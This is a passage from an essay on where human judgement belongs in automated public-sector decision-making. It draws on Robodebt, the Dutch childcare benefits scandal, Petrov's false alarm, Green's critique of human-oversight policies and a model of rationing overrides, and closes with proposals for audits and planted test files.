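The most recent official inquiry found both individual and institutional causes. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) examined six people and found that two had engaged in serious corrupt conduct, though it lacked admissible evidence to refer them for prosecution. It cleared the other four, including the permanent secretary and chief lawyer whom the stand-ins had replaced. One of the two people found corrupt had intentionally misled another department while officials were preparing the scheme.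 The inquiry blamed this partly on ignorance of the law in his branch, a rushed timetable and unreasonable pressure from above.

The other was a deputy secretary who had raised concerns about averaging in January 2015. Colleagues assured her that the scheme would not use it, and she later learned that it did. In 2017 she intentionally misled the Ombudsman, who was investigating. The factors the National Anti-Corruption Commission lists in her case are mostly her own failures to check, care and disclose. Yet she had noticed the problem two years earlier. A situationist would expect this inconsistency, and so would Aristotle in someone who knows what is right and fails to do it.

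### An internal memo in the Dutch benefits scandal

In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, a similar warning came from Sandra Palmen, a legal specialist at the tax authority's benefits office. Her manager had asked her to look at an investigation called CAF 11 Hawaii, in which the office had stopped payments to parents who had used the same childminding agency. In March 2017 she wrote that the office had acted reprehensibly and should compensate the parents. The office did not follow her advice, according to the record of a later debate in the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament.

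After a public outcry, the government asked the accountancy firm PwC to trace what had happened to the memo. PwC's *Reconstructie en tijdlijn van het 'memo Palmen'* (2021) quotes a March 2020 message in which an official wrote that the benefits office had rejected Palmen's proposal. Managers did set up a working group on compensation in the weeks after she wrote the memo, but the parents got no prompt remedy. Parliament received the full memo only on 4 December 2020, according to the government's letter *Aanbieding onderzoek PwC* (2021), almost four years after Palmen wrote it.

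Palmen had advantages that Taylor lacked. She was a lawyer, her manager had asked for her opinion, and the country's highest administrative court had just ruled against the tax authority in a related case. It took integrity to write such a blunt memo, but the office had also given her the job of finding legal mistakes. The office had no rule requiring anyone to act on her findings or pass them to someone independent.

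She later became the junior minister responsible for putting the scandal right. In September 2025 officials wrote an internal memo warning that affected parents were not getting all the relevant documents. According to her ministry, the warning never reached her (de Kruif, *Memo over niet-verstrekken toeslagenstukken bereikte staatssecretaris Palmen niet*). If that is true, even a leader who knew from experience how unwelcome memos are treated could not rely on receiving them.

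Many Dutch scholars responded to the scandal by calling for a more humane and individual approach. Ranchordás (2024), in *The Invisible Citizen in the Digital State*, doubts that this would be enough. She wants governments to look instead at how digital systems and administrative procedures together keep people from using their rights. The Palmen case partly supports this view, because the parents had a conscientious official on their side but still needed a procedure that gave weight to the official's opinion.

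### Stanislav Petrov's false alarm

People who believe in individual judgement often mention Stanislav Petrov. On 26 September 1983 he was the duty officer at a Soviet command centre when a new satellite system reported that the United States had launched a nuclear missile, followed by four more. Petrov correctly told his superiors that it was a false alarm. The system had apparently misidentified sunlight reflected from clouds as the flare of rockets.

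Petrov later gave several reasons for his decision. He thought a real attack would involve far more than five missiles, he knew the system was new and unreliable, and ground radar had not confirmed the launch. He also said he had put the odds of a real attack at about even. This was mainly a judgement about facts, although his unwillingness to help start a nuclear war may have made him weigh them more carefully. His case is therefore weak evidence about whether a reviewer would notice that a correct output was unjust.

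It is unclear how much depended on Petrov. He could not launch missiles, and the officers and politicians above him might have doubted the warning too. The Soviet system was better designed than Robodebt in that it put a person between the satellites and the high command and gave that person a second source of information.

Even so, another officer might have passed the alarm on. Petrov said that his colleagues were professional soldiers who had learned to obey orders, whereas he had a civilian education. He was an engineer who knew the system's weaknesses, and he was on duty that night only because he was filling in for someone. Where the design left room for judgement, it mattered a great deal who was on duty. But a defence that depends on who happens to be working is a poor one, and his superiors did little to encourage others to act as he had, since they reprimanded him for failing to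 fill in the log.

### The character of those who choose the design

The evidence favours the claim that design sets the range of possible outcomes. Milgram's participants, Taylor and Petrov all show that people in the same position act differently. Taylor and Palmen show that good conduct may change nothing if the organisation can ignore it. The third claim is the weakest because it depends on people reliably acting heroically, and the best examples of heroism are memorable partly because they are rare.

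But somebody has to choose the design, and Robodebt shows how much depends on that person's honesty. Australia already had an ombudsman, a tribunal, government lawyers and a standard form for telling ministers whether a proposal needed new legislation. Each safeguard worked only if someone earlier in the process told the truth. Officials filled in the form wrongly. The minister at the time received the proposal as one of 51 in his budget submission, and the National Anti-Corruption Commission decided that he was entitled to rely on his department's advice.

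The inquiry nevertheless thinks a better rule would very probably have stopped the scheme, or forced the government to change the law first. The rule would require a competent independent lawyer to approve any such proposal in writing before ministers considered it. This would not remove the need for virtue, since the lawyer might be lazy or timid, but a single dishonest official could do less damage. The government had already adopted the Royal Commission's similar recommendations on legal advice by February 2026.

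Maintaining a good design takes character too. A manager who cuts caseloads has to defend the cost every year, even when nothing goes wrong. She must also protect an official whose override turns out badly, and read the memo that says her own project is unlawful. Doris doubts that most people have robust virtues, and advises them to think ahead and avoid situations in which they are likely to behave badly. A manager can follow this advice by deciding in a quiet week that every refusal needs a written reason. That takes less courage than objecting to a particular refusal while 60 files are waiting.

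She is also further from the claimants than her staff are, so Bauman's argument about distance applies more strongly to her. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that the benefits agency consult frontline staff when designing new programmes, and that its senior managers spend some time in frontline jobs. They would then meet people who had received demands for money they did not owe.

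## Where human judgement can be placed to have more effect

An official who reviews claims corrects one decision at a time, while the people who design the software settle thousands at once, often without noticing that they have made a moral choice. Lawmakers might therefore do more good by moving some human judgement from the end of the process to the design stage, or to a hearing, an appeal or a phone call.

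### From the counter to the software

Bovens and Zouridis (2002), in *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies*, traced how front-line officials in two Dutch public services lost their discretion. Officials who awarded student grants used to know many of the students. They phoned to ask how students were getting on, and estimated the income of shopkeeper parents who kept poor accounts. They also gave women less than men on the grounds that women could sew their own clothes. One head of department saw a student arrive by car and decided that the student could pay for his own education.

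Computers took over decisions on students' applications in stages. By the early 1980s, officials mostly pressed a button to accept what the computer proposed. After a new law in 1986, the computer decided alone, and a person looked at an application only if the student objected. Traffic fines changed more suddenly. Before 1990, a police officer could let a speeding driver off with a warning, and a prosecutor could reduce the fine if a road sign had been missing. Cameras and computers then began issuing fixed fines, and the law no longer allowed that reduction.

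Bovens and Zouridis argued that discretion had moved to the system designers, legal staff and IT experts who decide what vague terms mean and which databases to connect. For instance, the designers of the student grant software built in their own reading of the rules on travel expenses, and a court later rejected that reading. Officials' views on cars or sewing no longer affected students' grants, but officials could no longer make allowances for students either.

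Partly automated offices may combine the disadvantages of human and automated decision-making. Bovens and Zouridis cite research by Groothuis and Svensson, who found that decisions complied better with the law when software fully supported them. Most errors occurred where the software gave incomplete support and officials relied on it too heavily. Many oversight laws produce a similar arrangement.

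*Automated Discretion* (Zouridis, van Eck and Bovens, 2020) reports that computers decided 77 per cent of Dutch child benefit applications in 2014 and about 90 per cent of the 11 million tax returns submitted each year. Officials handled the rest, mostly because the software had flagged a risk or lacked data. The software therefore determines which cases a person sees. Not everyone agrees that discretion has moved, though. The paper cites research by Jorna and Wagenaar, who found that front-line staff still interpret and choose, but less visibly. For example, an official who knows which entry on a form will lead to approval still has some power over the decision.

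### An honest mistake, from the file back to the form

Suppose a cleaner earns £1,200 every four weeks. A housing form asks for his monthly pay, and he writes £1,200. But he gets 13 payments a year, so his monthly average is £1,300. The software compares the form with his tax record, finds £100 a month missing and flags him for possible fraud.

A reviewer who phones him may understand the mistake within a minute and cancel the penalty, but that helps only one man, and only if his file reaches a reviewer with time to phone. A data analyst could help everyone who makes the same mistake. Zouridis and colleagues note that data analysis can separate common errors from possible fraud, and a shortfall of exactly one-thirteenth is easy to recognise. The form's designer could do better by preventing the mistake: the form could ask how often people are paid and the software could calculate the monthly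 figure. Lawmakers could also decide that a penalty requires proof of intent.

Moving human judgement further from individual cases helps more people but relies on less knowledge of each person. No designer would anticipate a man who filled in the form wrongly two days after his wife died, so he still needs someone who can hear what happened and cancel the penalty.

Acting early also matters because mistakes spread. In the Dutch systems that Zouridis and colleagues describe, agencies use one another's income figures to make decisions. When an agency withdrew a wrong entry, the software sometimes could not delete it, and staff could only add a note that it was inaccurate. A housing office reviewer who clears the cleaner may therefore leave the wrong figure in use elsewhere.

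Bovens and Zouridis want agencies to publish their forms, decision trees and checklists so that people can challenge the choices in them. That would work well for the cleaner's form, but less well for a language model instructed to treat small discrepancies as honest mistakes. Although anyone could read the instruction, claimants' groups would need to test the model on sample cases to find out how it applies the instruction.

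### Green's case against relying on reviewers

In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2022) argues that governments should scrutinise the decision to use a system before they ask anyone to supervise it. He examined 41 documents: 23 laws or bills, eight pieces of official guidance, and ten manuals, policies and court rulings on American risk tools. Twenty of them restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, 14 stress that officials keep their discretion, and seven require human involvement to be "meaningful".

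Green finds two flaws in these policies. The first is that people can't reliably do what the policies ask of them. Agencies usually adopt an algorithm because it predicts better than their staff, and then ask the same staff to judge its predictions, which is harder than making their own. He cites research in which people followed bad advice, rejected good advice and made racially biased adjustments. Explanations often increased their trust in wrong answers, and training reduced automation bias without removing it.

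The other flaw is that the promise of oversight makes a bad system look safe and shifts the blame to junior staff. In Detroit, police arrested a Black man after a facial recognition system wrongly matched him to a suspect. The police chief blamed sloppy investigators, although he had admitted that the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time. Green thinks the chief and the suppliers were more responsible, because they had chosen to use the system.

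Green also thinks many policies contradict themselves. In the *Loomis* case, the Wisconsin Supreme Court praised risk scores for improving sentencing, but upheld the sentence because the judge would have imposed it without the score. If a score may never change a sentence, courts have no reason to use it. Green thinks that if officials must often override a system to make it acceptable, the agency should improve it or stop using it. He also thinks even perfect reviewers could not justify a system with an unjust purpose. In a surveillance system, for example, they would improve accuracy and so make the system harder to oppose.

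His alternative has two stages. In the first, an agency must justify the system in writing. Some uses, such as facial recognition by the police, he would ban outright. For the rest, the agency must ask how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is, given what is at stake:

| | Decision needs little discretion | Decision needs much discretion |
|---|---|---|
| Less trustworthy algorithm | Mainly or only people, with the algorithm helping where research shows a benefit | People alone |
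| More trustworthy algorithm | Mainly or only the algorithm | Mainly or only people, with the algorithm helping where research shows a benefit |

In the housing office, checking whether income falls below a limit needs little discretion, but deciding whether a carer should wait six months needs a lot. If the agency wants people and software to work together, it must also show that the combination works. Green suggests testing it first in cheap experiments with members of the public, then with the staff who will use the system, and monitoring it once it is running.

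In the second stage, the agency publishes its report and waits for democratic approval. Green's model for local government is Cambridge, Massachusetts, where departments have needed the city council's approval for surveillance technology since 2018. National agencies could publish a proposal, invite comments and explain how they responded to them.

### Whether institutions review any better

Green's evidence is stronger on accuracy than on ethics, because many of the experiments he cites measure only whether an override improves a prediction. Later field evidence is also more favourable to human judgement, at least in Colorado's child protection teams. Green accepts that better design might improve oversight, but says how much it could do so is an open question.

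Green's proposal also relies on institutions that have often failed. Robodebt passed several official checks because civil servants misinformed the checkers. Green could reply that those checks were internal to government, whereas the report he proposes would be public, so a welfare lawyer could have spotted the income averaging. That is a real advantage, but only if the officials who write the report mention the averaging.

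Elected politicians may not understand what they are approving. Zouridis and colleagues describe a Dutch parliamentary inquiry which found that politicians were far more enthusiastic than realistic about IT, and they conclude that political control of IT is still quite limited. They also report that at the agency that collects traffic fines, a small group of developers in a separate building regularly proposes minor software improvements to the managers. A council that approved a system only once would miss most of these changes, but voting on all of them would take up nearly all its time.

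Voters may also approve a system that treats a minority badly, since few of them expect to claim housing support. Green puts the burden of proof on agencies that want to use an algorithm. An agency that keeps its human process doesn't have to show that the process is fair, which the old Dutch grant office would have struggled to do. Green does say that rejecting an algorithm doesn't have to mean keeping the existing process.

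These objections don't justify the policies Green criticises. A council can at least refuse a system, which no reviewer has the authority to do. But it cannot hear from the widower with the wrong form, so Green's proposal leaves open where people should judge individual cases.

### What a person can see and change

The possible places for a person differ in what they let that person learn and alter:

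| Place | What the person can see | What the person can change |
|---|---|---|
| Review of a recommendation | The file, usually without the claimant | One decision |
| Hearing before the decision | The file and the claimant's own account | One decision, before it does harm |
| Appeal | The file, the account and the reasons for refusal | One decision, after some harm, and sometimes the reading of a rule |
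| Contact for people in difficulty | What stops someone from applying or replying | Deadlines and paperwork, but rarely the decision |
| Team discussion | The file and what colleagues notice in it | One decision, more slowly |
| Study of past overrides | Patterns across many cases | The rule for later claimants |
| Design of the system | Laws, statistics and typical claimants | Almost every decision |

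A hearing gives an official the most information for a moral judgement, because the official can ask questions before anyone loses a home. It also takes the most time per claimant, so an office that offered one to everybody might have a long queue for help. The office could instead hold hearings only before refusals that would leave someone without housing or income.

Human contact is cheaper than a hearing and helps people who would never reach one. The Dutch fines agency at first wanted no contact with the public and left its telephone number off its penalty notices. Agencies later added help desks, but Bovens and Zouridis say that the staff mostly gave information and practical help. A sympathetic person on the phone can explain the form to the cleaner but can't cancel his penalty. Bovens and Zouridis suggest a charter that guarantees an individual assessment by a member of staff to anyone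 who asks.

Two other recommendations are hardship clauses, which let an official depart from a rule when it produces a plainly unjust result, and panels of citizens who help improve the system. The two work best together, because officials can record each exception they make and the panel can ask whether the rule should change.

Before an office builds past overrides into its software, someone has to read the recorded reasons and decide which of them deserve to become rules. If officials had mostly excused carers who wrote good letters, software trained simply to copy their overrides might learn to reward good letters. In Colorado, team discussion brought more facts into individual decisions, and a panel could discuss possible rules in the same way.

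### Who appeals

Human review on appeal helps only the people who appeal. Green argues that many people lack the means or the knowledge to ask for human review, and that those who do ask may wait a long time while the harm continues. He gives no figures. According to Bovens and Zouridis, few drivers appealed against automated fines.

In 2023, American patients with private Medicare plans appealed against about 12 per cent of refusals to approve treatment in advance, according to KFF, a health research organisation. The insurers fully or partly reversed more than 80 per cent of the challenged refusals. In plans sold on the federal government's marketplace, people appealed against fewer than 1 per cent of refused claims. These figures cover refusals by people as well as by software.

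These totals show that appeals are rare, but not who makes them. To find out, researchers would have to link appeal records to claimants' health, income and education. Who appeals matters because appeals can make a system less equal even when every appeal succeeds. Suppose software wrongly refuses 100 confident claimants and 100 who are ill or overwhelmed. If 40 of the first group and five of the second appeal and win, appeals correct 45 wrong refusals. But the software had treated the two groups alike, and now 60 confident claimants and 95 ill or overwhelmed ones remain wrongly refused.

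An office can reduce this gap by automatically sending some refusals to a second official before anyone complains, especially where the file mentions illness, debt or a recent death. It could also let a doctor or social worker appeal on someone's behalf.

### Rationing a limited number of exceptions

Wherever an office places a person in the process, it may be able to allow only a limited number of exceptions. A shelter has a fixed number of beds, for example, and a manager may tolerate only a few overrides a month. In *Budgeting Discretion*, Pokharel, Das and Fowler (2026) ask how an official should use those exceptions.

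In their model, two households compete for one place in each period. The default rule gives it to the household that is worse off, and an override gives it to the other one if that household would benefit more. The official can use *K* overrides in *T* periods. She should use one only if the gain is at least

*V*(*τ* − 1, *k*) − *V*(*τ* − 1, *k* − 1).

Here *τ* is the number of periods left, including the present one, and *k* is the number of overrides left. *V* is the total welfare she can expect from that point on if she makes the best possible decisions. The value of saving an override is the difference between *V* if she saves it and *V* if she uses it.

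In an invented example, a housing official has one exception left and two more claimants to see, and she wants to prevent as many weeks of homelessness as she can. An exception would prevent none for half of all claimants, four weeks for 40 per cent, and 40 weeks for 10 per cent. If she saves it for the last claimant, she can expect it to prevent 5.6 weeks (0.4 × 4 + 0.1 × 40), so she should refuse the first claimant if that person faces four weeks. This policy prevents 9.04 weeks on average, compared with 8.4 if she helps the first person who would benefit at all.

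Now suppose that an exception would prevent 11.2 weeks for half of claimants and none for the rest. The average is again 5.6 weeks, but she has no reason to hold out for a rare emergency and should help the first person who would benefit. Pokharel and colleagues prove more generally that, under their assumptions, how often an ideal official uses overrides depends on the shape of the distribution of gains and not on their size. Counting days instead of weeks would multiply every figure by seven without changing her decisions. When a few people would benefit far more than the rest, she should save her overrides for them.

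The patient policy has a moral drawback that the model leaves out. Two people with the same need can receive different answers because of the date. A claimant who faces four weeks of homelessness gets nothing if he comes first, but gets the exception if he comes last and it is still available. In the model, the official also knows exactly how much each exception would achieve, so she never makes a bad override. Results are measured only by total welfare, so passing over the neediest household counts as an improvement whenever someone else would gain more.

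Pokharel and colleagues compared their model with records of homeless services in St. Louis from 2008 to 2014. Caseworkers there placed households in emergency shelters or in transitional housing, which was scarcer and offered more support. The caseworkers used no algorithm or scoring formula, so the researchers inferred a rule for their usual practice from 34 facts about each household and treated any departure from it as an override. Some of these departures may instead reflect errors in the inferred rule.

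Caseworkers' departures from the usual practice varied with the supply of places. When about four more households than usual had left transitional housing in the previous week, the odds that a caseworker would send a household to a shelter against the usual practice fell by 19 per cent. When about six more than usual had left the shelters, those odds rose by 16 per cent. The odds of any departure from the usual practice were also 24 per cent higher on Mondays than from Tuesday to Friday, and lower in November, December and June than in October, when the federal financial year begins.

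The model predicts that officials will use discretion more freely when doing so is easier, but we could expect that without the model. Pokharel and colleagues accept that staffing or a different mix of households could explain the calendar pattern. Still, the records suggest that a household's chance of unusual treatment depended partly on the week it arrived, which is hard to reconcile with judging each case on its merits.

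A limit on how many automated decisions an official may override is reasonable when those decisions allocate something scarce, such as beds, but not when it only reflects how many overrides a manager will tolerate and the software has misapplied the law. An official who is allowed five overrides a month and finds six unlawful refusals should be able to correct all six.

### Deciding what the person is for

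The legal scholars Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price argued in 2023 that lawmakers often add a person to a system without saying what the person is supposed to do. They list nine roles, including correcting errors, stopping the system in an emergency, giving reasons, protecting people's dignity, taking legal responsibility and slowing the process down. Where a person should be placed depends on the role. For example, someone who audits a random sample of files may catch many errors but does nothing for a claimant who wants to be heard.

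Johann Laux separates reviewers who help make a decision from those who correct it afterwards. He wants the law to assume that reviewers may be incompetent or badly motivated. His principles of institutionalised distrust draw on the sociologist Piotr Sztompka, who argued that democracies earn trust by building distrust into their institutions. The principles include making reviewers justify their decisions, appointing them for limited periods and having them decide together.

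Laux and Ruschemeier point out that the EU's AI Act makes a system's supplier responsible for helping reviewers stay aware of automation bias, although some causes of the bias lie in the organisation that employs them. For example, only the employer can reduce the number of files a reviewer has to check, even if the supplier puts a warning on the screen.

Banks puts more weight on cooperation. Drawing on research by Pakarinen and Huising, she suggests that officials who use a system should help its developers repair data and monitor models, and that developers should study how an office works instead of only interviewing individual experts. An official who had cancelled three penalties like the cleaner's could then get the form changed. Banks does not test this theory.

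Laux's distrust conflicts with Banks's cooperation. Officials who work closely with developers will find more faults, but they may become reluctant to say that the whole system should be abandoned. An office could ask its own staff to improve the software and pay outsiders to judge whether to keep using it.

### Planted cases, audits and protected time

Whatever arrangement an office chooses, it can test whether its reviewers make a difference by planting test files among the real ones. Files with obvious errors show only whether reviewers read critically. To test ethical judgement, the office should also plant some files with accurate facts and a good reason for an exception, such as a sick parent, and others with a touching letter but no good reason. An independent panel should read these files beforehand, and the office should use only those on which the panel agrees. Staff should know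 that test files exist, but not which ones they are.

The results would show roughly how often reviewers correct unjust decisions and how often they wrongly change sound ones. A few files reveal little about any one reviewer. Someone who misses all of 20 planted injustices might still catch as many as 14 per cent of injustices in the long run, so managers should combine results across the office before drawing conclusions.

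Audits should cover the decisions where reviewers agreed with the system as well as those they overrode. Suppose reviewers override 100 of 10,000 decisions, and an auditor reads those 100 and a random sample of 300 from the other 9,900. If 15 of the 300 are unjust, reviewers have probably approved about 495 unjust decisions. If none are, the true rate could still be about 1 per cent, or 99 decisions.

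Reviewers also need time that managers cannot take back when the queue grows. The housing official with 60 claims in a seven-hour day could spend half an hour on each of six, including a phone call. That would take three hours and, without more staff, leave less than four and a half minutes for each of the other 54, down from seven.

The office could test whether the exchange is worthwhile by choosing three of the six files at random and letting the software choose the other three. Auditors would then check which decisions the official changed and whether the hurried ones got worse. If she corrects as many injustices in the random files as in those the software chose, the software is no better than chance at finding the people who need her.
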